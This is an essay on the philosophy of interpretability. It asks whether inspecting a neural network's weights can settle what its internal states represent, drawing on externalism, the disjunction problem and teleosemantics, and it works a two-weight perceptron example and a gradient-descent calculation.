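# Whether inspecting a model's weights can settle what its internal states mean

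## What interpretability reads and what it is for a state to mean something

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a trained neural network has learned and how it computes its outputs, by examining the network's insides as well as its behavior. Researchers often describe their findings in terms of meaning. They write that one part of the network stands for horses and another for the truth of a sentence, and some hope to find the part that stands for a hidden goal. Philosophers have asked for decades what makes an inner state, in a brain or a machine, stand for one thing rather than another. Many of them think this depends partly on the system's history or surroundings. A file of weights contains neither, so it is unclear whether inspecting the file can settle what the network's states mean.

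### Weights, activations and the tools for reading them

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm runs the network on examples, scores the outputs against some objective, and changes the weights a little at a time to improve the score. The data, the objective and the sequence of updates make up the network's training history. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, but different inputs still produce different activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network calculates between input and output.

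In a network that writes captions for photographs, each photograph produces a list of perhaps a thousand activations at a given layer, one for each unit, or neuron. The list defines a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things, so researchers seldom find the most convenient case, a neuron that is active only for horses. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that a network can represent more items in a layer than the layer has neurons by giving the items directions in this space that are almost at right angles to one another.

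Researchers therefore look for directions as well as neurons. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that researchers treat as standing for one concept, such as *horse*. If $v$ is the horse direction and $h$ is the list of activations for a photograph, $v \cdot h$ gives the strength of the feature on that photograph. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as one whose activation both predicts the presence of the concept and makes a causal difference to the network's behavior where that concept is involved. They add that a direction that meets both conditions may be only one of several structures in the network tied to the same concept.

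A researcher can find the horse direction with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. The researcher labels a few thousand photographs "horse" or "no horse", records one layer's activations for each, and trains the probe to predict the labels. If the probe succeeds on new photographs, the layer carries information about horses, but the part of the network that writes the captions may not use it.

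A sparse autoencoder is a second network that needs no labels and approximates the activations using a few features out of many: $h \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$, where the $d$'s are directions and, for any one photograph, nearly all the $a$'s are zero. Researchers look at the photographs on which one direction is strongest and, if these show horses, call it the horse feature. The number of features depends on the experimenter's settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the problem of "feature splitting", in which one autoencoder may return a single feature where another returns several finer ones (foals and racehorses, say), and researchers lack a principled reason to prefer either result.

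In an intervention, a researcher changes an activation or weight to see what changes downstream. She can delete the horse component from the activations and check whether horses disappear from the captions, or add a multiple of $v$ while the network processes a photograph of an empty field and check whether a horse appears in the caption. She can also replace the feature's value with the one it took on a different photograph, a technique called activation patching. If the captions change as expected, she has evidence that the network uses the feature rather than merely containing it.

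Weight inspection, in the strict sense, is any method whose only evidence is the weights and the activations they produce on chosen inputs.

### Vehicle, content and error

Researchers use the word "feature" both for parts of a network and for properties of the things it represents. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known interpretability papers. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that weights connect features, which means that features are inside the network. In the same paper, they wrote of neurons that recognize "dog related features", meaning features of the dog. Philosophers distinguish the two as vehicle and content. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries content, and the content is what the item is about, or what it represents as being the case or as something to bring about. On a map, the ink lines are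 the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content. In the captioning network, the vehicle is activity along the direction $v$, and the content, if the researchers have it right, is *horse*. A researcher who has located, measured and manipulated the vehicle can be quite certain about it and still be wrong about the content.

A state that has content can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a person who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. Her state has the content *cat*, but its target on this occasion is the paper. A state misrepresents when its content does not fit the situation in this way. Many philosophers think that a state must be able to misrepresent to count as a representation. If applying a state to a dog or to paper could never be wrong, the state would not exclude dogs or paper,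 and so it would not mean *cat*.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, turn this into a three-part test. An internal item represents a property during a task if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do the task, and the item could misrepresent the property. Probes help test whether the item carries the information, and interventions help test whether the system uses it. It is much less clear which tool would help test whether the item could misrepresent the property.

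### The disjunction problem

If a state means whatever reliably triggers it, then it can never be wrong. Suppose the horse feature activates on a photograph of a cow at night, and the network captions it "a horse in a field". Calling this a mistake assumes that the feature means *horse*, but the only evidence for that so far is that the feature activates when horses are present. It also activates when cows are present at night. If its triggers determine its meaning, the feature means *horse or cow at night*, which is true of the photograph. We can remove any other apparent error the same way, by widening the meaning to include that case.

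This is the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces it to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor and connects it with an older distinction between two kinds of meaning. Smoke means fire in a "natural" sense, which cannot be false, because if there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. The sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even if Colleen is well. Beliefs can also be false and keep their meaning, but a correlation alone provides only natural meaning.

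An obvious repair is to count only what triggers the state under normal conditions, which would exclude cows seen at night, but the encyclopedia lists several reasons why this fails, most of them Fodor's. If only horses trigger the state in good light, its content could still be *horse in good light*. Even if that is its content, something still has to explain why the state keeps that meaning after dark, when its triggers are different. Specifying good light also doesn't settle which link in the causal chain the state represents. Reflected light, a camera sensor and a grid of pixel values lie between the horse and the feature, and all of them covary with the feature both day and night. So *horse-shaped pattern of pixels* is as good a candidate as *horse*. Philosophers have proposed other repairs, but none has won general agreement.

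The online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* applies the problem directly to interpretability. One speaker, John, observes that researchers commonly search for a vector that is active if and only if horses are involved. If the network sometimes errs, no such vector exists, and the true horse vector will look polysemantic because cows at night also activate it. A researcher who sorts features by what activates them might then discard the horse vector she was looking for. The other speaker, Steve, makes a related point about a classifier that labels a raccoon "cat". People call this an error because they judge the classifier by their own standard, whereas the philosophical project was to find a standard that belongs to the system.

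Comparing networks with each other does not help settle what their states mean. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises the disjunction problem against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large networks come to resemble one another internally because they all approximate a single underlying reality. The evidence for this resemblance comes from measuring whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar. Two captioning networks that both place cows at night close to horses would score well on such a measure whether they shared a meaning or made the same mistake.

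John's description of current methods as mostly correlational gives interventions too little credit, but they face the same difficulty. Adding the horse direction to an image of an empty field produces the word "horse" in the caption, and so does a cow at night. The later layers handle the feature the same way whatever caused it, so the labels "horse" and "horse or cow at night" predict the same results. The word "horse" in the caption doesn't settle which label is correct, because English speakers supply that word's meaning.

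Geiger and his co-authors make a similar point more formally. They describe a small circuit for a matching task, in which one variable records whether two faces show the same expression. Suppose a network follows this circuit except that one pair of faces with different expressions puts it into the state it normally enters for matching ones. Relative to the circuit, the network has misrepresented that pair. But a second circuit, with the exception written into it, describes the network's causal structure exactly, and relative to that circuit the network has made no error. The network is therefore in error only if we prefer the simpler, less accurate description. Geiger and his co-authors suggest two reasons to prefer it. The simpler description may predict behavior better, or a larger system around the network may treat the odd response as a mistake and correct it. That larger system is not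 in the weights. The weights might determine which description is simpler, but we would still need to explain why the convenience of a description should make a state false.

A commenter on the *Misrepresentation as a Barrier* dialogue doubts that the problem is serious, arguing that error is just bad prediction. Suppose an observer shines a flashlight on the animal and sees black-and-white spots. An observer who confidently expected a brown coat was wrong, but one who gave even odds to each had a state that really did mean *either horse or cow at night*. This is a good reply because it ties content to what a system does next, without appealing to the past. But the expectation of a brown coat is itself an inner state, so the same question arises about what makes it an expectation of a brown coat rather than of *a brown coat, or spots in certain cases*. The regress may be short where a network's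 prediction can be compared with the facts, as with the next frame of a video. It is harder to see where it stops for a feature many layers from the output.

Steve's own answer appeals to functions, in the sense that the heart's function is to pump blood. A stopped heart still has that function, so a function sets a standard that an item can fail to meet. If the horse feature's function is to indicate horses, then it malfunctions when a cow activates it, and its content does not expand to include cows.

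### Externalism and exact duplicates

If functions come from the past, then what a state means depends on something that an examination of its present condition might miss. Philosophers had arrived at a similar conclusion by another path. In 1975 Hilary Putnam asked his readers to imagine Twin Earth, a planet exactly like this one except that the clear liquid in its rivers and lakes is not H2O but a different compound, XYZ. The year is 1750 and nobody on either planet knows any chemistry that could tell the liquids apart. Oscar, on Earth, has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, and both use the word "water". Putnam held that Oscar's word refers to H2O and his twin's to XYZ, since that is the stuff each has been dealing with all along. Nothing inside the two men differs, so what is inside them cannot determine what they refer to; in Putnam's phrase, "'meanings' just ain't in the head". As the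 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* explains, others soon extended the argument from words to thoughts: Oscar believes that water is wet, and his twin has no beliefs about water at all. (The human body is mostly water, which spoils the duplication, but Putnam had other examples, such as aluminum and molybdenum, without this flaw.)

Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman case removes history instead of changing the surroundings. Lightning destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his physical replica, which behaves just as he would have. In a passage quoted in Ruth Millikan's *On Swampkinds*, Davidson concludes that the replica recognizes nobody because it has never met anybody, and that he cannot see how it could mean anything or have any thoughts. Many readers find this hard to believe, and philosophers now use the case mostly as an objection to theories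 that make content depend on history.

Externalism is the view that content depends partly on facts outside the system, such as its history or environment. Content that depends on such facts is called wide content. Narrow content depends only on the system's internal state, so exact duplicates share it. Philosophers disagree about how much content is wide. Some think nearly all of it is. Others, such as Gabriel Segal, deny that Putnam's case shows that any of it is. Still others hold that one belief can have both wide and narrow content.

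The externalist idea most relevant to trained networks is etiological function. An item's etiological function is what it is for, as fixed by the past effects for which it was selected or retained. Larry Wright gave an early version of this idea in the 1970s. Roughly, an item's function is to do a certain thing if that thing results from the item's being there and the item is there because it does it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Theories that base content on such functions are called teleosemantic, and their defenders usually accept that two physical replicas can differ in what their states refer to. Natural selection is the standard source of these functions, but several philosophers also allow learning to supply them, and the dialogue's speakers suggest that training a network might too.

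### Two senses of "settle"

Dennis Stampe, an early defender of causal theories, used the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. It is a picture of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. Examining the print cannot reveal a property that makes it a picture of her, because photographing Trudy could have produced an identical print. But the print might show a bracelet that only Judy wears, and someone who knew about the bracelet could then confidently identify her.

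The same distinction applies to whether weights settle content. Weights might *fix* content, meaning that two networks whose states differ in meaning must also differ in their weights or in the activations those weights produce. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* addresses this sense when it defines externalism as the position that contents depend "in a constitutive manner" on things in the external world. Alternatively, weights might be *evidence* for content, as the bracelet is evidence for Judy. Williams and colleagues similarly distinguish a theory of what grounds content from the methods researchers use to ascribe it.

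Externalists must deny that weights fix all content, but they can still treat weights as excellent evidence of it, just as foresters date trees by their rings even though the rings do not make the trees old. Twin Earth and Swampman therefore do not show on their own that interpretability cannot discover what a network's states mean. That conclusion also requires that the weights of actual networks keep too little trace of the history or surroundings on which meaning depends, which is an empirical claim that no thought experiment can establish. Internalism does not guarantee that interpretability will succeed either. Even if all content were narrow, and so fixed by the weights and activations, researchers might have no reliable way to read it.

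## Why identical weights could carry different meanings

Nobody has ever met a pair like Oscar and his twin. Neural networks are much easier to duplicate, because a network's weights are just a list of numbers, and this lets an externalist state the case against weight inspection quite exactly. Write $W$ for a network's weights, $X$ for the inputs an inspector tries on it, $H$ for its training history and $E$ for its present environment. The argument then runs:

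1. What weight inspection reports about a state's content depends only on the weights and the inputs tried. The report is some function $f(W, X)$.
2. The content itself also depends on history or environment. It is some function $C(W, H, E)$.
3. Two networks could have the same $W$ and still differ in content, because their histories or environments differ: $C(W, H_1, E_1) \neq C(W, H_2, E_2)$.
4. An inspector who tries the same inputs on both networks gets the same report, so the report is wrong about at least one of them. No method of weight inspection is right about every possible network.

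Trying more inputs doesn't help, since $X$ can already be as long as the inspector likes.

Premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2. Suppose every difference in history or environment that mattered to content also left some difference in the weights. Content would still depend on facts outside the network, as externalists hold, but someone who knew how to interpret those differences could work out the content from $W$ alone, and $f$ could be right every time. The argument therefore needs two different histories or environments that are compatible with exactly the same weights.

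### Two runs of one perceptron

The perceptron is one of the oldest and simplest trainable networks, and a version with two weights is small enough to train by hand. It multiplies each of two sensor readings by a weight and adds the results to get a score, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. A positive score is a vote for the label $+1$ and a negative score is a vote for $-1$. Training starts from the weights $(0,0)$. After each mistake, the training rule adds the label times the input to the weights, and a score of zero counts as a mistake. With just two examples, $(2,1)$ labelled $+1$ and $(1,2)$ labelled $-1$, training goes like this:

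| Step | Input | Label | Score | Outcome | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | +1 | 0 | mistake | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 2) | −1 | 4 | mistake | (1, −1) |
| 3 | (2, 1) | +1 | 1 | correct | (1, −1) |
| 4 | (1, 2) | −1 | −1 | correct | (1, −1) |

There are no mistakes left to correct, so training stops at $(1,-1)$.

Suppose that the first sensor measures red light and the second measures green. On a fruit farm, someone holds a ripe berry in front of the sensors and then an unripe one, and labels the ripe one $+1$. In a toy factory, someone does the same with two beads, one painted red and the other green, and labels the red one $+1$. The readings match, so the arithmetic is the same at every step and the two runs produce identical weights.

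An externalist may say that a positive score means *ripe berry* in the farm's machine and *red bead* in the factory's. If someone puts a red bead with readings $(3,2)$ in front of each machine, both do the same sum and produce a score of 1. On this view, only the farm's machine has made a mistake, because it has taken a bead for a berry.

Even different readings can produce the same weights. Training on $(3,2)$ labelled $+1$ and $(2,3)$ labelled $-1$ also ends at $(1,-1)$.

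The example also shows why premise 1 is hard to dispute. An inspector can hold real berries in front of either machine, but the network receives only a pair of numbers, and a bead that produces the same pair gets the same score. She might learn more by reading a sticker on the casing or phoning the farm, which would be sensible but wouldn't be weight inspection in the strict sense.

### Whether externalism applies to networks

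Premise 2 is more open to challenge, because externalists developed their view for people, not networks. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that it also applies to networks. They imagine that a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, but she learns nothing from it.

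Cappelen and Dever propose that SmartCredit's outputs are about high risk because it was scored during training against past cases that people had labelled high or low risk. They think the diagram is the wrong place to look for this content. They compare looking for content inside a network to looking for a banknote's value in its molecules or threads, when the note has value because of how people use it.

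The bank tells Lucie that other training data could have made the same program assess political affiliation, but only by giving it different weights, so SmartCredit is not a case of identical weights. For exact duplicates, Cappelen and Dever use people and a version of Twin Earth. The perceptron is the machine version of that case.

Cappelen and Dever also describe a program that tries to divide 5009 by every whole number from 2 to 5008, finds no divisor, and prints that 5009 is prime. They hold that the output means this because of the computation behind it. If so, a duplicate program's output would presumably mean the same thing anywhere, and the argument from duplicates may not apply to states about arithmetic, though it still applies to states about berries, water or people.

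*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that externalism does not automatically give a language model's words a reference. In Saul Kripke's version of externalism, people can use a name for someone they know almost nothing about, because they inherit its reference through a chain of earlier speakers. But each new speaker has to intend to use the name as the others did, and the paper's argument relies on this requirement. Cappelen and Dever agree that SmartCredit has no such intentions, but they argue that intending and pointing are the human way of doing something more general, and that being scored against labelled cases could play the same role for a machine.

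If the skeptics are right and neither perceptron means anything, premise 3 fails, because two systems without content cannot differ in content. This would not help an interpretability researcher much, since there would be no content to find. Requiring an intention also makes more sense for words than for inner states, since a frog, for example, doesn't intend to defer to other frogs. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) reports wide agreement among philosophers of cognitive science that an internal state gets its content through some natural relation to things outside the system, such as a correlation with a causal basis. A perceptron can stand in such a relation without intending anything.

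### How far away the represented thing is

Another way to reject premise 3 is to deny that either perceptron represents anything as distant as a berry or a bead. Perhaps a positive score means only *the first reading is higher than the second*. That meaning is the same on the farm and in the factory, and anyone can read it off the weights.

The horse feature raised the question of which link in a causal chain a state represents, which philosophers call the distality problem. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* illustrates the problem with cells in a toad's midbrain that respond to worms. A theory based on evolutionary function might imply that the cells represent worms because the toad's visual system has the function of activating them when worms are present. But the system also has the function of activating them when a worm-shaped pattern falls on the retina, since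 that is how it detects worms. A complete history of toads would include both facts, so it would not settle whether the cells represent worms or the patterns.

The perceptron's training likewise rewarded it both for separating ripe berries from unripe ones and for separating $(2,1)$ from $(1,2)$. An externalist who appeals to training history therefore still needs a reason to say that its states represent the berries rather than the readings. Theories that rely only on the information a state carries have a similar difficulty. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián argue that such theories pick the wrong point in the causal chain as what the state represents.

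Fred Dretske conceded that the internal states of very simple systems aren't about distant objects. Garson reports that Dretske saw no principled way to say what a state is about in an organism with only one way of detecting something, such as a bacterium that finds north with an internal magnet. By contrast, if an animal can detect a snake by sight or by sound, either the image or the sound can trigger its snake state. The state is therefore about the snake, which the two have in common, rather than about the image or the sound.

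Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, takes it as a basic fact that perception represents outside objects rather than light waves or retinal images. According to Garson, Schulte's explanation relies on constancy mechanisms, which keep a perceptual state stable while the sensory input varies. A tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it approaches, although its image on the retina grows, so the perceptual state can't represent any particular image. Schulte also prefers the least disjunctive candidate for what the state represents, which rules out a long list of images joined by "or".

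The perceptron also has a small constancy mechanism. Its score is $x_1 - x_2$, so stray light that raises both readings by the same amount leaves the score unchanged. This isn't enough to support the externalist, because all the readings that produce a positive score share a simple, non-disjunctive property, which is that the first is higher than the second. Schulte's preference for simple contents therefore gives us no reason to think the score represents the berry rather than the sensor readings.

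Dretske dealt with the list of triggers differently. Some animals can learn new signs of the same thing, as when a kangaroo rat that already knows rattlesnakes by sight and sound learns to recognize them by smell. No fixed list of triggers can be the content of a state that keeps acquiring new ones. A network can acquire new triggers during training, but not once its weights are frozen. If a state represents a distant thing, rather than its triggers, because it can acquire new triggers, then a finished network's states do so only because of its past training, and their content depends on the network's history.

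So the two-weight perceptron is a weak example of distant content, and a critic can reasonably insist that both machines' states mean the same thing. If the critic treats larger networks the same way, the horse feature in the captioning network would be about patterns of pixels, and a language model's states would be about strings of text. Weight inspection could then settle what those states mean, but researchers who want to know whether a model has a belief about its overseers would get an answer about character strings. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a tricky question whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, though he thinks such models can represent at least the structure of the world beyond language.

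A network whose states more plausibly have distant content, such as one that recognizes berries by sight and by smell, would be a stronger example. But it would need many more weights, and two different histories would be much less likely to produce identical values for all of them. Actual duplicates with different histories are therefore hardest to find in the cases where premise 3 is most plausible as a claim about meaning.

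### Past training and present surroundings

Premise 2 mentions both history and environment, which pose different problems for an inspector. Chalmers notes that teleological theories rely on correlations in the environment where a system evolved or learned, while informational theories rely more on its current environment. We can see the difference if the farm and the factory swap machines. All four perceptrons below have the weights $(1,-1)$. The last two columns give the meaning of a positive score, assuming for the sake of argument that the score has distant content.

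| Trained on | Now sorts | Meaning if the past decides | Meaning if the present decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| berries | berries | ripe berry | ripe berry |
| berries | beads | ripe berry | red bead |
| beads | berries | red bead | ripe berry |
| beads | beads | red bead | red bead |

If a network's present surroundings determine what its states mean, the inspector's problem is mostly practical. She can visit the factory and see what is on the conveyor belt. Chalmers warns that it may not be obvious in advance how to describe the relevant environment, and some of the facts may be unknown, but nothing rules out looking them up. Networks with the same weights and training but different surroundings are common. A company creates them whenever it installs copies of a weights file in two places.

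If a state's meaning depends on its history, the evidence needed to determine that meaning may no longer exist. In *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, Hundertmark (2023) lists a similar point among the standard complaints about history-based theories, which is that they make content hard to know because nobody knows the relevant history. The complaint has more force for animals than for networks. Nobody recorded the evolution of toads, but a developer may still have a network's training data, though someone who downloads only the weights will not.

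Hundertmark argues that theories on which content depends only on the present run into trouble, though they would make an inspector's job easier. If a visual state has content only while the eyes can keep it in line with the world, then it loses that content in a dark room or behind a blindfold, which is hard to believe. The perceptron's states would likewise lose their content whenever someone switched off the lamp above the conveyor belt. The natural reply is that darkness is not a normal condition for the machine. Hundertmark responds that the most plausible account of what is normal refers to what the system was designed or selected for, and so to its past.

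A perceptron can also have no relevant past. Programmers often start training from random weights, which might happen to be $(1,-1)$. This machine would be the perceptron's version of Swampman, and on a strict history-based theory its scores would mean nothing. Landau and Keren describe a softer position, due to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, on which a new Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it by interacting with its environment, learning from feedback and building up stable patterns of success. Suppose the farm runs its usual training on the random machine. The machine makes no mistakes, so the training rule never changes its weights. If successful use under feedback is enough for content, its scores come to mean *ripe berry*, even though inspecting the machine before and after training would reveal no difference.

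### What the duplicates share

Externalists can accept all of this and still agree that the duplicates have much in common. Both perceptrons sort every pair of readings the same way, with the boundary where the two readings are equal. In both, raising the second reading lowers the score. If the inspector changes the second weight in either from $-1$ to $+1$, its score for $(1,2)$ becomes positive. Every state in one plays the same causal role as its counterpart in the other.

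The same would hold for every probe, sparse autoencoder and intervention in a larger network. An inspector can establish that a network treats two inputs differently, that one component passes the difference to another, and that removing the component changes the output. The argument is compatible with all these findings and concerns the further step of inferring what in the world a state is about from the role it plays.

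Without that step, the inspector can predict just as well how the machine will score the next pair of readings, but she can't tell from the causal role alone whether it made an error when it accepted the bead. She can also describe the content in a way that fits both machines, such as *whatever kind of thing around here reflects more red than green*. This is close to one of three ways Chalmers thinks interpretability could accommodate externalism.

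### Why weights may still be good evidence

Cappelen and Dever go further and conclude that content cannot be found by looking at a system's internal computational structure. Their own definition of externalism is more careful, and allows that internal states help determine content. Even if internal states played no part in determining content, the conclusion would not follow, because weights could still be evidence of it, as tree rings are evidence of a tree's age without determining it.

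The argument from duplicates shows that no inspector can be right about every possible network. She may still be right about nearly all the networks she ever meets. How much the weights should change her mind about a network's history is given by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{berries} \mid W)}{P(\text{beads} \mid W)} = \frac{P(W \mid \text{berries})}{P(W \mid \text{beads})} \times \frac{P(\text{berries})}{P(\text{beads})}$$

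For the two perceptrons, the first ratio on the right is 1, because both histories lead to $(1,-1)$ with certainty. Seeing the weights therefore doesn't change her beliefs about which history occurred.

A network trained on photographs is likely to be different. Berries have leaves and seeds, and beads have drilled holes. If the inspector finds a component that responds to leaves, she might judge such weights a thousand times more likely after training on berries than on beads. If she started from even odds and concluded that the network was trained on berries, she would be wrong about one time in a thousand. Real weights may be less informative than this, but they do retain some information about training. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes a language model's weights as encoding information about its training data.

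To show that inspection fails in practice, an externalist therefore needs a stronger version of premise 3, namely that the weights of actual networks are often about equally likely under histories that give their states different contents. The two-weight perceptron meets this condition because it can record almost nothing, which makes it a poor guide to networks with billions of weights.

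## How training could fix what an internal state represents

An externalist who thinks the farm's machine represents ripe berries and the factory's represents red beads has to explain how training could make that difference, even though both runs ended with the same two numbers. The usual explanation comes from teleosemantics, which bases content on etiological functions. Roughly, a state represents horses if selection or learning kept it because it carried information about horses, or because whatever used it could succeed only when horses were present. The state's correlation with horses must help explain why it exists.

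A trait's past effects can help explain why it exists now, even though an effect cannot bring about its own cause. Justin Garson's *Functions and Populations* (2024) raises this puzzle with zebras, whose stripes, on the leading theory, deter biting flies. The stripes of earlier zebras deterred flies, those zebras left more offspring, and living zebras inherited the pattern. If training gives a network's states their content, something in training has to play the part that reproduction plays for zebras.

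### Users, producers and learning

Some monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. David Papineau's essay *Teleosemantics* uses Ruth Millikan's terms, in which the monkey that calls is the producer and the monkey that responds is the consumer. What a call represents depends on the consumer. The leopard call is true when running into a tree helps the listener survive, so a leopard call set off by a shadow is false.

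Millikan applies the same analysis to states inside a single animal. A frog flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, and the consumer of its visual state is the system that catches prey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan holds that the state represents frog food, because snapping fed past frogs only when there was food where they snapped. A frog that snaps at a plastic pellet has therefore misrepresented it as food.

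Karen Neander argues instead that a perceptual state represents whatever the mechanism that produces it has the function of responding to. For the frog this is something small, dark and moving, so the frog represents the pellet correctly even though the pellet is no use to it. She and Schulte argue that theories like Millikan's fit badly with vision science, in which a visual system represents visible surface features before hidden ones, such as being nutritious.

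Nicholas Shea keeps Millikan's focus on success but allows more processes to give something a function. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iwan Williams lists three that Shea accepts: natural selection, a disposition's contribution to keeping an individual organism alive, and learning from feedback. Each process stabilises some dispositions and lets others disappear, and an outcome counts as a success if producing it helped stabilise the disposition. Shea's theory is the easiest of the three theories to apply to a network because it doesn't require reproduction.

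These theories can give different answers even when everyone knows the whole history. Paul Pietroski imagines the kimu, color-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a brain state that responds to red. The kimu enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every dawn to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at that hour. The mutation spreads only for this reason. Pietroski thinks the state obviously represents red, and points out that a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means something like *fewer snorf this way*.

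Networks can easily end up like the kimu. Suppose one agency supplied nearly all the horse photographs used to train the captioning network, and it prints a watermark in the corner of every picture. Training might produce a feature that responds to the watermark, which later layers use to write "horse". Suppose the network then captions a watermarked photograph of a tractor "a horse in a field". A follower of Millikan can say that the feature means *horse* and has misrepresented the tractor. A follower of Neander can say that it means *watermark* and is correct, and that the mistake happens in the later layers. An interpretability researcher could find the watermark detector by intervention and repair the network without deciding between them. But even with a complete training log, she couldn't say what the feature means without choosing a theory.

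### What one update does to one weight

Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, changes the weights in small steps. A single path through the captioning network shows what drives each step. An earlier unit that responds to manes has activation $x$. A weight $w$ connects it to the horse feature, whose activation is $a = wx$. Another weight $u$ connects the feature to a score for the word "horse", $z = ua$, and the network converts the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. (A real network adds many more terms to $a$ and $z$, but these don't affect the argument.) The value $y$ is 1 if the training caption contains "horse" and 0 if it doesn't. The loss $L$, which measures how bad the prediction was, is $-\ln p$ when $y = 1$ and $-\ln(1-p)$ when $y = 0$.

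The chain rule shows how much the loss would change if $w$ changed slightly:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial w} = (p-y)\cdot u\cdot x$$

Gradient descent then subtracts a small multiple of this derivative from $w$. With $x = 2$, $w = 0.5$ and $u = 1$, the score is 1 and the probability of "horse" is 0.73. If the caption contains "horse", the derivative is $-0.27 \times 1 \times 2 = -0.54$, and a step size of 0.1 raises $w$ to about 0.55. That change alone would reduce the loss on this photograph from 0.31 to 0.29. If a cow at night activates the mane unit as strongly and the caption says "cow", the derivative is $+1.46$ and $w$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.35.

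The three factors correspond quite well to what teleosemantics requires. The first, $p - y$, is the network's error. The second, $u$, measures how much later layers use the feature. If $u$ is zero, $w$ doesn't change, however well the feature correlates with horses, so this error shapes the feature only through the later layers that use it. The third, $x$, is the incoming information. Fred Dretske's version of teleosemantics has a similar structure, in that learning has to recruit a state both for indicating something and for causing a movement.

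This shows that training *changes* a weight because of its effect on the loss. For a weight to have an etiological function, training should also *keep* it because of its effect. Many training runs include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step removes one ten-thousandth, a weight that makes no difference to the loss will lose over 99% of its value in 50,000 steps. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, a weight stops changing only when

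$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \lambda w,$$

where the derivative is now an average over the training data. A positive weight stays positive because reducing it would raise the loss, and each round of training restores what decay removes. This comes close to Larry Wright's formula, on which an item has a function if it is there because of what it does. Without weight decay the case is weaker. A useless weight can then survive simply because nothing pushes it away, much as an emu keeps its wings.

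### Whether this counts as selection

Zebras reproduce, but training usually involves just one network. Garson has argued since 2011 that selection doesn't require reproduction, only that some items last longer than others because of what they do. His main example is the brain, where some connections between neurons persist and others wither. According to Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Garson thinks that Millikan's theory cannot account for the products of this neural selection, or for behavior that an animal learns through reward. On his broader theory, both have functions. Training a network resembles neural selection and learning through reward more than it resembles evolution.

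Garson requires the retained items to belong to a population. The features within a single network arguably do, because the chain rule gives them all the same error term. They compete in a fairly literal sense, since one feature's success limits another's growth. Once a mane feature has brought $p$ close to $y$, hardly any error remains, and a hoof feature that would have helped just as much receives almost no update.

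A stricter critic could reply that natural selection tries out actual variants and discards the failures, whereas gradient descent calculates which small change would help and makes only that one. This difference would matter a great deal in a theory of evolution, but it is less clear why it should matter in a theory of functions. The derivative depends on what the feature contributed to the network's latest predictions, so that contribution helps explain the feature's next value. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) follows Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière in treating training as selection through learning.

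The strict critic would also need another source for these functions, and designers' intentions are the obvious candidate. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) reports Clint Hurshman's 2024 objection that engineers don't know what the components of an opaque network do, so they can't have intended a component to do it. If Hurshman is right and training is not selection either, a network's features may have no functions unless present use can supply them. The 2026 paper, which counts Patrick Butlin's 2023 work among the defenses of the training-based approach, proposes that present use can do so and calls the results "deployment functions".

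On Millikan's theory, a new item can also derive its function from the function of whatever produced it. The blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes such a chain, in which evolution optimised the human, the human optimised gradient descent, and gradient descent optimised the language model. The post says a theory of meaning doesn't need to include this ancestry. That seems sensible, because every language model has much the same ancestry, so it can't explain why two features in one model differ in content, though the errors that shaped each feature might.

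### Pre-training and fine-tuning

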